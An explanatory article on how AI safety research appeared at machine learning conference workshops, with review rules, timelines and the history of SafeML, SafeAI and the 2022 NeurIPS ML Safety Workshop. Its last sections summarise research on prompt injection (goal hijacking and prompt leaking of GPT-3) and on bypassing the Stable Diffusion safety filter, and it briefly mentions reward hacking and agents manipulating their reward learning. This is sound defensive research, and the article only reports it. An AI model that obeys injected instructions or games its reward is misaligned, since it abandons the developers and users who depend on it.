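# Safety workshops at machine learning conferences as a substitute for main-track acceptance

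## What a workshop paper is and how it differs from a main-track paper

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, not in journals. The three most important annual conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each has a main track, whose papers pass full competitive review and appear in the published proceedings. Each also hosts workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single subject whose own organisers choose the papers. For years the main tracks accepted little AI safety research, and much of it appeared at workshops instead. Some of these workshop papers were later accepted to a main track, but others were never accepted anywhere else.

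The organisers of a 2022 NeurIPS workshop used "ML safety" to cover four kinds of research. Robustness research aims to keep models working under attack and in unusual conditions. Monitoring research seeks ways to detect problems with a model or its use, such as a hidden function planted during training. Alignment research aims to make models pursue the goals people intend. Systemic safety research deals with the setting around the model, for example by using machine learning to defend computer networks or help institutions make better decisions. The conferences' current topic lists don't exclude this work. ICML's 2026 call for papers lists robustness and safety under "trustworthy machine learning", and ICLR's 2027 call includes safety among its societal considerations.

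### The main track

Authors upload an anonymous paper to OpenReview, the website that the main conferences and most of their workshops use to handle submissions. The 2026 NeurIPS rules allow nine pages of content, plus references and appendices. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Reviewers write their reports, and an area chair (a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers) writes a summary judgement. The authors can then respond to each review in up to 10,000 characters, but may not revise the paper. The reviewers and the area chair discuss the responses, first with the authors and then without them, and the area chair makes a decision together with a senior area chair. If the paper is accepted, the authors upload a final version and the conference makes the reviews public.

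Most submissions fail. The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661, which works out at 26.6%. The figure of 27.4% that ICLR (2026) gives needs a second look. It is 5,355 accepted papers over all 19,525 valid submissions, and that total includes 5,042 papers that their authors withdrew and 779 that the chairs threw out for breaking the rules. Of the 13,763 papers that stayed in until a decision, ICLR accepted 39%. (Presumably many of the authors who withdrew had seen their reviews and drawn the obvious conclusion, so the lower figure is probably the fairer guide to how hard it is to get in.)

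Main-track acceptance makes a paper archival. The proceedings hold its version of record, and the authors normally may not submit the same work elsewhere. From 2026, ICML authors can have a paper included in the proceedings without presenting it, and it remains eligible for awards. A workshop paper is nearly the opposite, since it is presented but not formally published.

A main-track paper matters to a machine learning researcher's career roughly as much as a paper in a good journal matters to a biologist's. Doctoral students build their theses from main-track papers, and hiring committees count them, partly because counting papers is faster than reading them. Research institutes also count them. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, MCML (2026), announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, listing 94 main papers and 16 workshop papers separately. A publication record now also affects how much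 a researcher may submit. Under the ICLR rules for 2027, researchers may submit at most one paper if neither they nor their co-authors have ever had a paper accepted at a major machine learning conference or journal. The ICLR chairs describe this as a way to "rate-limit" submissions.

### How a workshop comes about

Any group of researchers may submit a proposal for a workshop. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) describes the purpose of workshops as informal discussion of work in progress and future directions. A team of up to eight organisers gets three pages to describe the topic, their invited speakers and the expected audience, and two more pages to introduce themselves. They must also explain why the workshop should happen now.

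The conference's workshop chairs find reviewers for the proposals. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, recruited 353, and assigned at least two to each proposal. It accepted 102 of the 454 valid proposals, about the same acceptance rate as for main-track papers. The chairs read the reviews and settle the list by consensus rather than by adding up scores, and they try to keep a balance among research areas. Chairs and reviewers may not judge a proposal that has an organiser from their own institution or company. ICLR based the number of workshops for 2026 on how many rooms the venue had.

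In their advice for 2026, the ICML workshop chairs gave "AI Safety" as an example of a topic that has broad interest but probably won't set a proposal apart. They suggested something narrower, such as how models represent uncertainty when the data shift. They also warned that the first or second edition of a theme has a better chance than a long-running series. The NeurIPS chairs are neutral about series and judge each proposal on its merits for that year. Either way, researchers who depend on a workshop have to get it approved again each time, whereas the main track opens every year.

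Once a workshop is approved, its organisers issue their own call for papers, recruit their own reviewers and decide which papers to accept. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, asks for a committee large enough that each paper gets three reviews and nobody has to review more than three papers. Organisers and their doctoral students may not submit to the organisers' own workshop. At a minimum, organisers must stay out of decisions on papers from their own institution. The chairs set no acceptance rate or minimum standard for papers, and they don't require a round of author responses to reviews. There would be little time for one, since workshops have 31 days between the suggested submission date (29 August) and the deadline for notifying authors (29 September), compared with 141 days for the main track (6 May to 24 September).

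A reader can infer from a workshop acceptance that a few people close to the subject thought the paper worth discussing. Their judgement may well be better informed than that of main-track reviewers who work in other areas. But the paper didn't have to win the same competition as a main-track paper, and workshops vary in how selective they are.

Workshop papers also tend to report smaller or earlier-stage work. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* (Araujo, Dieng and colleagues) encourages every workshop to run a track for "tiny or short" papers, such as a test of one simple idea or a re-analysis of an earlier result. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML, which covers reverse-engineering the insides of models, invited work at any stage because the workshop is non-archival (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). The main tracks also have some room for early work. In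 2026, NeurIPS authors could label a submission "Concept & Feasibility", meaning a high-risk idea with preliminary results, though the organisers said they expected the bar to be high. Position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or experiment, go through a separate call at both NeurIPS and ICML.

### The NeurIPS rules on publication

For 2026, Zamzmi and colleagues write that all "NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival and therefore do not appear in proceedings." A non-archival paper still gets a poster or talk, and its authors can submit the work elsewhere. Each workshop's organisers decide whether to put accepted papers on OpenReview or another site, and they must tell authors their decision.

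Workshops are not a venue for work already published at another conference on machine learning or a related field. Work from the main NeurIPS conference should not appear in a workshop either, even as part of an invited talk. Organisers must state this clearly in their calls for papers and explain in their proposals how they will discourage people from presenting finished work.

The ban on published work already appeared, in the same words, in Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues' *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023* and in Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou's *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025*. Neither contains the sentence that makes every workshop paper non-archival. In both years the chairs said only that good workshops "note the archival status of their submissions", which suggests that the status could differ between workshops. The written rule therefore changed from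 leaving archival status to each workshop to making all workshop papers non-archival. How much practice changed is harder to say, because any workshop could already declare itself non-archival, and the 2026 text still includes the request to note the status.

Main tracks normally forbid dual submission, where the same work is under review at two venues at once, but they make an exception for workshops. NeurIPS allows it if the workshop is non-archival, and it tells reviewers who recognise a paper from a workshop not to mention this, because it could reveal who wrote the paper. ICML exempts work from workshops "without published proceedings". If the workshop is archival, NeurIPS treats the workshop paper as prior work when the authors overlap, and it may reject a submission that adds too little to it.

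Under these rules, a workshop paper may later appear in a main track, but a main-track paper is not supposed to appear later at a workshop. So when the same work appears both at a NeurIPS workshop and in a main track, the workshop version should be the earlier one.

A workshop paper isn't always new work. The chairs list the ban on published work among their "expectations" rather than their hard constraints, and they attach no penalty to it, whereas a workshop that misses the notification date loses its free tickets and may be cancelled. Because the ban covers only published work, authors can also submit a paper that a main track is still reviewing. ICLR's rule is looser still. Araujo and colleagues write that workshops should not "primarily" be a venue for published work, including work from ICLR's own main track, which allows some of it.

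### One paper's year

Two hypothetical doctoral students start work in early 2026 on a way to detect hidden triggers in language models. The NeurIPS main-track deadlines are 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers. By then the students have one promising experiment, so they don't submit.

By late August they have enough for five pages, which they send to a NeurIPS workshop on 29 August. They keep running experiments for the next main-track deadline, ICLR 2027, which takes abstracts until 18 September and papers until 25 September. They submit the full version there. Both versions are then under review at once, which is common practice, and by 29 September they know that the workshop has accepted the short one.

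ICLR releases its reviews on 5 November, and the students can respond to their reviewers until 18 November. The workshop meets on 11 or 12 December if it is in Sydney, and on 12 or 13 December if it is in Paris or Atlanta. ICLR's final decisions are due on 16 December, so anything the students learn while presenting their poster comes too late for the ICLR version. If ICLR accepts the paper, the workshop will have been a preview of it, and few people will remember the five-page workshop version.

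If ICLR rejects the paper, the students can use the comments from December to revise it for ICML. Abstracts are due on 14 January 2027, according to ICML's *Forty-Fourth International Conference on Machine Learning* page, and *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives 22 January as the submission deadline. That leaves about six weeks after the workshop for revisions. The students could also try another workshop at ICLR, where the suggested submission deadline is 1 February, decisions are due by 26 February and the workshops meet at the end of April. ICML itself runs from 31 July to 6 August. A paper accepted there will have taken a little under a year from its first workshop submission, including one rejection, and the proceedings need not show that it began as a five-page workshop paper.

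If they had made the May deadline instead, NeurIPS would have sent its decision on 24 September, almost four weeks after the suggested date for workshop papers. Authors who want a workshop as a fallback therefore have to submit to it before they know whether they need it. If the main track accepts the paper, they should withdraw it from the workshop. If the main track rejects it, the workshop submission still stands, and they can also submit to ICLR, whose paper deadline is the day after the NeurIPS decision, provided they submitted an abstract by the ICLR deadline six days before that decision. In 2023 the suggested date for workshop papers was 29 September, a month later than it is now.

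### Why authors send papers to workshops

In *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, Matthew Jagielski, who works on privacy and security in machine learning, answers a student's question about when to expect a conference version of a workshop paper. He writes that there is no single answer because people submit for different reasons, and he describes three common cases.

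Workshop papers most often present preliminary work, and the full version goes to a conference later. Researchers submit them to get early feedback, or just as an excuse to attend the conference. The full version can take a long time to appear. Jagielski mentions a 2020 workshop paper of his whose full version was still not online when he wrote.

Some workshop papers never go on to a conference. This can be because the workshop is good enough to be the intended final venue, and Jagielski names AISec, a workshop on AI and security, as an example. The authors may also give up on a conference because the paper keeps getting rejected, another group has published the idea first, or they work in industry and don't need another publication on their CVs. One of Jagielski's own papers stayed a workshop paper because, after the release of ChatGPT, it would have needed more experiments to interest a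 conference.

Researchers also sometimes take a shortened version of a paper that is already under review at a conference, or already accepted by one, to a workshop to reach a particular community. At NeurIPS the ban would exclude an already published paper, but Jagielski often sees this practice at workshops that serve a close-knit field.

A workshop paper fully substitutes for a main-track paper only if it goes no further than the workshop. An early version is a step towards a main-track paper, and a shortened version publicizes a paper already submitted to or accepted by a main track. Jagielski says early versions are the most common. He bases this on what he has seen in privacy and security and gives no counts, though he expects it to hold for machine learning more broadly. The mix could be different in safety research.

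If a workshop paper has no later version after a year, its authors may have abandoned it or may still be slowly finishing it, and outsiders may have to wait to find out which. Citations don't settle the question either. Jagielski advises that nobody can go wrong by citing the conference version, though he would almost always rather read the preprint, the copy that authors post online without peer review, because they usually keep it the most up to date. Readers who follow that advice cite the conference version or the preprint, so their reference lists omit the workshop where the work first appeared.

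## Before 2022: the first AI safety workshops and their proceedings

By 2016, researchers worried about the long-term risks of AI were organising workshops at the main machine learning conferences. Most of these workshops had titles about reliability or security, and the organisers also invited papers on problems in existing systems. From 2019, another group, which included more safety engineers, ran workshops at two broader AI conferences and published the papers in permanent proceedings.

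### Reliability and alignment workshops, 2016 and 2017

Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and five colleagues held "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. Two of the organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems more capable than people. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that performed well in the past will keep doing so when its inputs change. He invited work on making systems robust, adapting them to new conditions, and monitoring them.

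The workshop returned on 9 December 2016 at NeurIPS (then abbreviated NIPS) in Barcelona. Its sponsors included Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on AI risk, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016) also listed value learning as a topic, the problem of getting a system to learn what people want when their wishes are too complicated to write down. But the abstract on the conference site, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, mentions only robustness, awareness, adaptation and monitoring, so anyone who read just the conference programme would have taken it for a workshop on dependable engineering.

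The workshop had 29 papers, according to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. CSER, a sponsor, wrote that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue", so at least one sponsor already saw them as somewhere to publish. CSER also described all 29 as AI safety papers, which is a generous count. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) picked out six papers from the whole conference that bore on long-term safety. Three were at this workshop, one was at a workshop on deep reinforcement learning, and two were in the main conference.

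One of the two main-conference papers was about teaching a machine its user's goals through instructive demonstrations, and the other was about exploring an environment without getting into irreversible situations. At the workshop, Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied why an agent that is still learning its reward might try to manipulate the learning process. Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell built on the main-conference paper about demonstrations, which Hadfield-Menell and Russell had co-written, using a variant of its set-up to study the drawbacks of making a robot too compliant. Krakovna's list is a personal selection, so it is weak evidence of how many safety papers the main track rejected, but it does show that the main track accepted some of this work in 2016.

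A third edition followed at ICML on 11 August 2017. Weller's *CfP* (2017) listed value alignment and reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend. Papers could be up to four pages long, and reviewers could see who had written them. There were two deadlines, so that some authors could get an early decision in time to arrange travel and others could submit late. The later deadline was 17 July, with decisions due on 31 July. The short papers and two-week review made it easy to take part.

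By December 2017 the organisers were willing to put alignment in the title. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues organised the workshop *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* at NeurIPS on 9 December. They invited work on learning complicated human preferences, engineering reliable systems, and coping with users who make mistakes or give incomplete instructions. The talks included Leike's *Learning Reward Functions* (2017) and Evans's *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (2017).

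### SafeML at ICLR 2019

ICLR used to have a single track for workshop papers. In 2019 it hosted workshops on separate topics for the first time, among them SafeML, which met in New Orleans on 6 May. Krakovna (2019), one of the organisers, writes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that a main goal was to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together. The organisers divided the field into robustness, specification (defining what a system is for) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it).

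Like today's NeurIPS workshops, SafeML was non-archival and allowed dual submission. Review was double-blind, and the organisers put accepted papers on the workshop website. ICLR's SafeML home page lists more than forty researchers from universities, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, who were apparently the reviewers. They included Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who worked on alignment, and Nicholas Carlini and Ian Goodfellow, who worked on attacks against models.

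SafeML accepted 35 papers, and Krakovna classed only 5 of them as long-term safety. Another 14 were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. The other 16 covered interpretability (5), safe reinforcement learning (3), other kinds of robustness (3), fairness (2), verification (2) and privacy (1). The organisers had asked for a much wider range of topics, but half of the near-term submissions were on adversarial examples.

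The five long-term papers were quite different from one another:

- David Krueger and colleagues showed that some learning agents have an incentive to change the task they face. A household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early, because that makes the prediction easier.
- Ryan Carey tested "quantilization", in which an agent picks at random from among the better actions instead of always taking the one it rates highest. In his modified test environments this avoided exploiting a faulty reward, and it beat both imitation learning and ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.
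- Vanessa Kosoy gave an algorithm that avoids irreversible traps by handing some decisions to an outside adviser.
- Zac Kenton and colleagues measured how well agents avoid catastrophes in unfamiliar grid-shaped worlds after training on only a few.
- Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that AI companies buy regulatory services from private firms that a government oversees.

The last of these was a policy proposal, which a one-day workshop could include alongside mathematics and experiments. About 100 people attended. The panellists agreed that better interpretability would help with every safety problem. They also linked adversarial examples to alignment, because a system that games its reward has, in effect, found an adversarial example for the reward function. They heard a warning that near-term and long-term problems can look alike but need different solutions.

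Other workshops of the period covered related topics but did not focus on long-term safety. ICML's 2019 workshop *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* had no official proceedings and allowed papers that were under review or recently published. In *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, an ICLR workshop on 7 May 2021, Chen, Xie and colleagues used "safety" to mean constraints that a system must obey, such as that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians. Open Philanthropy gave $3,000 for that workshop through its programme on risks from advanced AI, which had earlier given $6,771 for a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security. Open Philanthropy evidently thought meetings between machine learning researchers, security experts and safety researchers were worth funding, even at workshops that did not focus on those risks.

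### SafeAI, AISafety and the CEUR-WS proceedings

The AAAI and IJCAI conferences cover artificial intelligence in general, including planning and logic as well as machine learning. AAAI's workshops had published safety papers before. Its 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*, for example, published the proposal for quantilizers that Carey tested in a SafeML paper three years later.

The SafeAI workshop met at AAAI in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, and its sister workshop AISafety met at IJCAI in Macao on 11 and 12 August. Huáscar Espinoza, Xiaowei Huang, José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped edit the proceedings of both, according to dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* and *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*. CEUR-WS, a free online series of computer science workshop proceedings, published SafeAI 2019 as volume 2301 and AISafety 2019 as volume 2419.

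AAAI's *SafeAI 2022* describes the CEUR-WS series as archival only "in the sense that a paper cannot be removed once it's published". Authors keep the copyright and release the paper under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. The workshop's organisers compared this to posting a preprint on arXiv, and they let authors keep accepted papers out of the proceedings.

Authors keep the copyright, so CEUR-WS can't stop them from publishing the work again. But other conferences don't have to accept it, and the exemptions that ICML and NeurIPS now make for workshop papers may not cover one in a CEUR-WS volume. For authors who hoped to publish in a main track, the right to opt out was probably worth more than the copyright.

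Some papers were shown as posters at a machine learning conference before a workshop formally published them. Eckersley (2019) lists *Impossibility and Uncertainty theorems in AI Value Alignment* as a poster at NIPS 2017 and then a paper at SafeAI 2019, an AAAI workshop. In the subtitle, Eckersley argues that "your AGI should not have a utility function", where AGI means artificial general intelligence.

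In the call for IJCAI's July 2022 workshop, *AISafety 2022*, the organisers also openly welcomed papers that the main conference had rejected, and said that authors could include the reviews. They planned a special issue of a journal as well. Of all these workshops, AISafety came closest to an acknowledged substitute for main-track acceptance, because a rejected paper could still become a permanent publication. The review was lighter than a main track's, with two or three reviewers per paper who could normally see the authors' names.

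The two kinds of workshop had some speakers and reviewers in common. Goodfellow gave invited talks at both SafeML and SafeAI in 2019, according to CSER's *SafeAI 2019*, and Huang appears on SafeML's list of researchers. But SafeAI and AISafety drew more on safety engineering, the discipline that tries to show that an aircraft or a railway signal is safe enough to use. At AISafety 2019, John McDermid and colleagues gave an invited talk on a framework for safety assurance, the evidence and argument that an autonomous system is acceptably safe. SafeAI 2019 had a talk on assuring that machine learning meets its requirements.

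By early 2022 the contrast between SafeAI and SafeML was less sharp than this suggests. The SafeAI workshop met online on 28 February and 1 March 2022, and dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* lists 26 papers. Six of them have "reinforcement learning" in their titles, as do six of the 35 in SafeML's *Accepted Papers*, so that topic does not distinguish the two workshops. Adversarial attacks distinguish them better, since only two SafeAI titles mention anything adversarial, while Krakovna counted 14 papers on the subject at SafeML. SafeAI also had papers on engineering whole safety-critical systems, comparing types of image model for such systems, and legal responsibility for an AI system's side effects, so it would have been more useful than SafeML to an engineer certifying a braking system.

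### The unconferences beside NeurIPS

Some researchers met without papers. In 2016, OpenAI held a general machine learning unconference, a meeting whose participants set the agenda and lead the discussions themselves. Its block on AI safety became a broad introductory question-and-answer session, according to the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning* (2016).

Two years later, Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco planned an AI Safety Unconference for the last day of NeurIPS, where researchers with and without a background in safety could meet and discuss alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) lists a grant of 6,000 Canadian dollars (about 4,500 US dollars), on condition that the event went ahead. The event took place, and the fund's managers reported positive testimonials in *April 2019* (2019). A second unconference took place alongside NeurIPS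 in 2019. Adam Gleave, who researched AI safety at Berkeley, particularly liked the small discussion groups, which exposed him to new perspectives.

The unconferences are good evidence that safety researchers at NeurIPS wanted to meet each other and wanted more than the official programme offered. They are weaker evidence that researchers had papers and nowhere to send them, since unconferences don't take paper submissions. Doctoral students could find collaborators and advice there, but attending added nothing to their publication records.

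### The case for using machine learning's own venues

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside argued that safety research should become a normal part of machine learning. They called their approach Pragmatic AI Safety. Hendrycks had already had a paper at SafeML and co-organised a workshop on uncertainty and robustness (ICML, 2019).

Hendrycks and Woodside argued that machine learning researchers are very good at improving a metric once somebody has defined it. Benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same terms and detect small gains that later work can build on. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore proposed getting help from thousands of researchers by breaking long-term safety problems into smaller ones that people could measure now. They called these "microcosms" and compared working on them to testing a racing bicycle in a wind tunnel before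 taking it on the road. A microcosm has to keep what matters about the original problem, and they doubted that some grid-world experiments did.

They also thought that most safety techniques would not last. New methods had repeatedly replaced older ones in machine learning, and they expected something similar to happen to reinforcement learning, on which much alignment research then depended. Datasets, trained researchers and a culture of taking safety seriously survive such changes. They argued that if more people had worked on safety in 2009, many more professors would have been working on it by 2022 and could have recruited students of their own. The main conferences had published only 9 to 31 safety papers a year from 2019 to 2021, so on this view the field was far behind.

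They knew that peer review was unreliable. In a 2014 experiment, NeurIPS gave a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and 57% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, compared with the 77.5% expected from random decisions. They still wanted safety researchers to go through it. Anonymous reviewers tell young researchers things that their friends won't, and authors who expect a hostile reading prepare their papers more carefully. Outside reviewers also keep researchers in a subfield from talking only to each other, which is a risk at a workshop where everyone already agrees that the topic matters.

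Hendrycks and Woodside expected all this to bring more researchers, faster progress on well-defined problems, and more support for safety among the field's leaders, including those in China. But they worried that thousands of people doing safety research could also speed up advances in general AI capabilities. They therefore asked researchers to show with measurements that their methods improved safety without improving general capabilities. They meant their approach to complement the more theoretical work on alignment.

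SafeML gives some support to both sides of this argument. Adversarial robustness was a problem that researchers could define and measure, and it attracted more papers than any other topic, as Hendrycks and Woodside would predict. But they described progress on it as fairly slow, and the SafeML panel had warned that solutions to such near-term problems might not carry over to alignment. A good benchmark can attract researchers to a problem, but the number of papers doesn't show whether solving it would make a much more capable system safe.

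They also did not think that workshops alone would be enough. They believed that nearly all of the most important machine learning papers appeared at a few conferences, and that papers published only at workshops had little impact. Hendrycks nevertheless co-organised the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop later that year.

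## 2022: what the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop took in

The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety met online on 9 December 2022 as part of NeurIPS. NeurIPS lists five organisers: Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. Steinhardt, Krakovna and Hendrycks had organised earlier workshops on related subjects. Song and Carlini were known for work on computer security and attacks against models.

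NeurIPS (2022) accepted 63 of 106 workshop proposals, or 59%, compared with 22% in 2026. The workshop chairs wrote that they would have liked to accept many more but faced logistical and technical limits. Fifteen of the 63 workshops met online on 9 December, including one on trustworthy machine learning that covered some of the same topics as the ML Safety Workshop.

### The call for papers

The organisers took their four topics (robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety) from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which three of them had co-written. The paper presented all four as problems ready for research, and the workshop gave other people a reason to start on them. Its authors also included Steinhardt and OpenAI's John Schulman.

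In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks said he and his coauthors had written the paper for machine learning researchers because the effective altruism community, where much of the discussion of AI risk took place, was too small for the work. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and the field to take AI at least as seriously as safety at nuclear power plants. NeurIPS was an obvious place to recruit these researchers.

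In 2019 Krakovna and her SafeML co-organisers put fairness under "specification", along with reward hacking, side effects and learning people's preferences. The 2022 organisers left fairness out of their description on the conference programme and added systemic safety.

The organisers also described the workshop differently to different readers. On the programme, they wrote that "long-term and long-tail safety risks will grow in importance" and did not mention extinction. In an announcement for people already worried about AI risk, they wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risks. Under alignment, they asked for ways to stop AI agents from pursuing unintended subgoals and to make sure people could still correct them. They also explained how academic workshops work, so they evidently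 expected some readers who had never submitted a paper to one.

The claim to be first holds only on a narrow reading. The Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop in 2017 and SafeML in 2019 had both covered research problems behind these worries, and Krakovna had helped to organise one of them. The 2022 organisers were probably the first to ask authors so openly to write about existential risk, and to offer to pay for it.

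The ML Safety Newsletter advertised $100,000 in prizes for the workshop, with a deadline of 30 September. Half of the money was for the best papers, and half was for papers that discussed how their work related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI. This was a lot for a workshop. Open Philanthropy had given $3,000 to the whole ICLR workshop on security and safety the year before. The sum was ordinary for a safety competition in 2022, though. The same issue also advertised $50,000 for detecting hidden functions in neural networks, $250,000 for finding tasks on which language models get worse as they grow, and $625,000 for using machine learning to forecast world events. The FTX Future Fund was offering up to $1.5 million for a single piece of writing that informed its views on the future of AI.

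NeurIPS sent out its main-track decisions in mid-September, which left rejected authors about two weeks to shorten their papers and submit them to the workshop. The 2022 calendar, unlike the one for 2026, made it easy to use the workshop as a fallback, though one can't tell from the dates alone how many authors did.

### What the organisers accepted

The organisers accepted more than a hundred papers and gave ten of them best-paper awards, according to *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous* by AE Studio, a software and data science consultancy that won one of the awards. AE Studio does not give the number of submissions, so its figures don't show how selective the organisers were. If the organisers divided the best-paper money equally, each winning paper received $5,000.

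The NeurIPS workshop was large compared with earlier safety workshops. SafeML had accepted 35 papers, and SafeAI had published 26 earlier in 2022. The NeurIPS workshop's total was also more than double the 48 safety papers that the main conferences published that year, although that count uses a narrower definition of safety.

The table sorts 17 of the workshop's papers into the organisers' four topics. Fifteen attracted notice at the time of the workshop, and the other two had a best-paper award announced by their authors or university. A random sample might well look different, and several papers could fit more than one topic.

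| Topic | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 5 | Attacks on GPT-3; the Stable Diffusion safety filter; attacks on language models that detect malware; how robust agents are when they learn their goals from demonstrations; which images are easiest to attack |
| Monitoring | 6 | Detecting attacks from a network's internal activity; inputs unlike the training data (two papers); how a language model works out whom a sentence refers to; fooling a tool that visualises a network's features; a formula for how performance changes with scale |
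| Alignment | 5 | Avoiding side effects; debate as an aid to human judges; goals that a reward cannot express; building safety constraints into an agent's reward; aligning systems whose goals change |
| Systemic safety | 1 | Reconciling the content policies of countries, companies and individuals |

The scaling formula is the hardest to classify. It is under monitoring because people who can predict how a larger model will perform are less likely to be surprised by it, but it would fit just as well at a workshop unrelated to safety. The paper on malware detection could go under systemic safety, which included computer defence, but that topic would still have only two papers. The low count is not surprising, since systemic safety was the newest of the four topics and the least familiar to machine learning researchers.

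Adversarial attacks were still a popular subject, as they had been at SafeML. Most early research on adversarial examples was about image classifiers, but in the 2022 sample, researchers were also attacking language models and the filter on an image generator, both of which the public was already using.

Many of the other papers were conventional research that a main track might also have accepted. For example, "Interpretability in the Wild" identifies particular components that a language model uses to work out whom a sentence refers to. Readers can appreciate a detailed result like this without sharing worries about AI.

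Some papers were a more natural fit for a workshop. In *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested debate, an idea from alignment research in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, debate might help people supervise systems that know more than they do. Parrish and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions about a text, along with arguments for one correct and one incorrect answer. The arguments did not help people answer better.

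The result is useful to anyone hoping to supervise powerful AI through debate, because it gives a reason to doubt that the method works in its simplest form. It doesn't refute debate in general, since longer exchanges or trained judges might do better. Negative results are hard to publish in a main track, where a reviewer can always ask whether the set-up was wrong. At a safety workshop, many readers already cared about debate and wanted to know how the test had gone.

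Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford contributed a more philosophical paper. Reinforcement learning researchers often assume that any goal amounts to maximising a numerical reward. Skalse and Abate offered counterexamples, such as an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. This instruction concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it, and they argued that no reward of the usual kind expresses it. They called such goals "modal tasks".

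Skalse and Abate also wrote one of the prize-winning papers with Charlie Griffin and Lewis Hammond. An agent that pursues a goal single-mindedly may do damage along the way, such as knocking over a vase on the shortest path across a room. The four researchers used measures of an agent's impact to discourage such damage while letting the agent finish its task, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*.

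### "Ignore Previous Prompt"

AE Studio's winning paper was about GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that many companies were building into products in 2022. A developer could make a translation service, for instance, by writing an instruction in plain English, adding the user's text, and sending both to the model as one piece of text. A user could therefore type something that looked like a new instruction, and nothing guaranteed that the model would treat it only as text to translate.

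In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied how easily a malicious user could attack a language model that has been given a developer's instructions. In goal hijacking, the attacker gets the model to do something other than the developer's task, such as print an insult instead of a translation. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to reveal the developer's instructions, which a company may regard as a trade secret.

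To study these attacks systematically, Perez and Ribeiro wrote PromptInject, a program that builds attack prompts from a template. Researchers can swap parts of the template to see which changes make an attack more or less likely to work. Perez and Ribeiro also released the code.

"Ignore Previous Prompt: Attack Techniques for Language Models" found that simple, handwritten inputs were enough to misdirect GPT-3, and that an attacker needed bad intentions but very little skill. It also noted that GPT-3 is random and can give different answers to the same prompt, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. A few failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that an attack won't work, particularly if the product will have a million users.

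Perez and Ribeiro described PromptInject as a framework for "prosaic alignment", which means aligning systems built with existing methods. The judges gave it an award for adversarial robustness, which seems the better label. In goal hijacking, the model follows the attacker's instructions rather than the developer's, and this is a familiar kind of problem in computer security. The two descriptions are still compatible, because a company can't rely on a model to pursue the intended goals if any user can replace them with a sentence.

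### The Stable Diffusion safety filter

Stable Diffusion is a program that generates images from written descriptions. Its developers released it openly in August 2022 with a filter to block explicit images. They had obscured how the filter worked and documented it poorly, so companies building products on Stable Diffusion could not easily tell what the filter would catch.

In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues attacked the filter to find its weaknesses. They first showed that it was easy to generate disturbing images that passed the filter, then reverse-engineered its rules from the released software. The filter checked images against only 17 concepts. It was designed to catch sexual content and did not block violence or gore.

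Missing some examples of a subject the filter covers is a separate failure from leaving the subject out. Developers can try to fix the first by making the filter more accurate, but greater accuracy won't help if they never included violence. Users who knew about the omission could add their own check, but most had no way to know because the documentation was poor.

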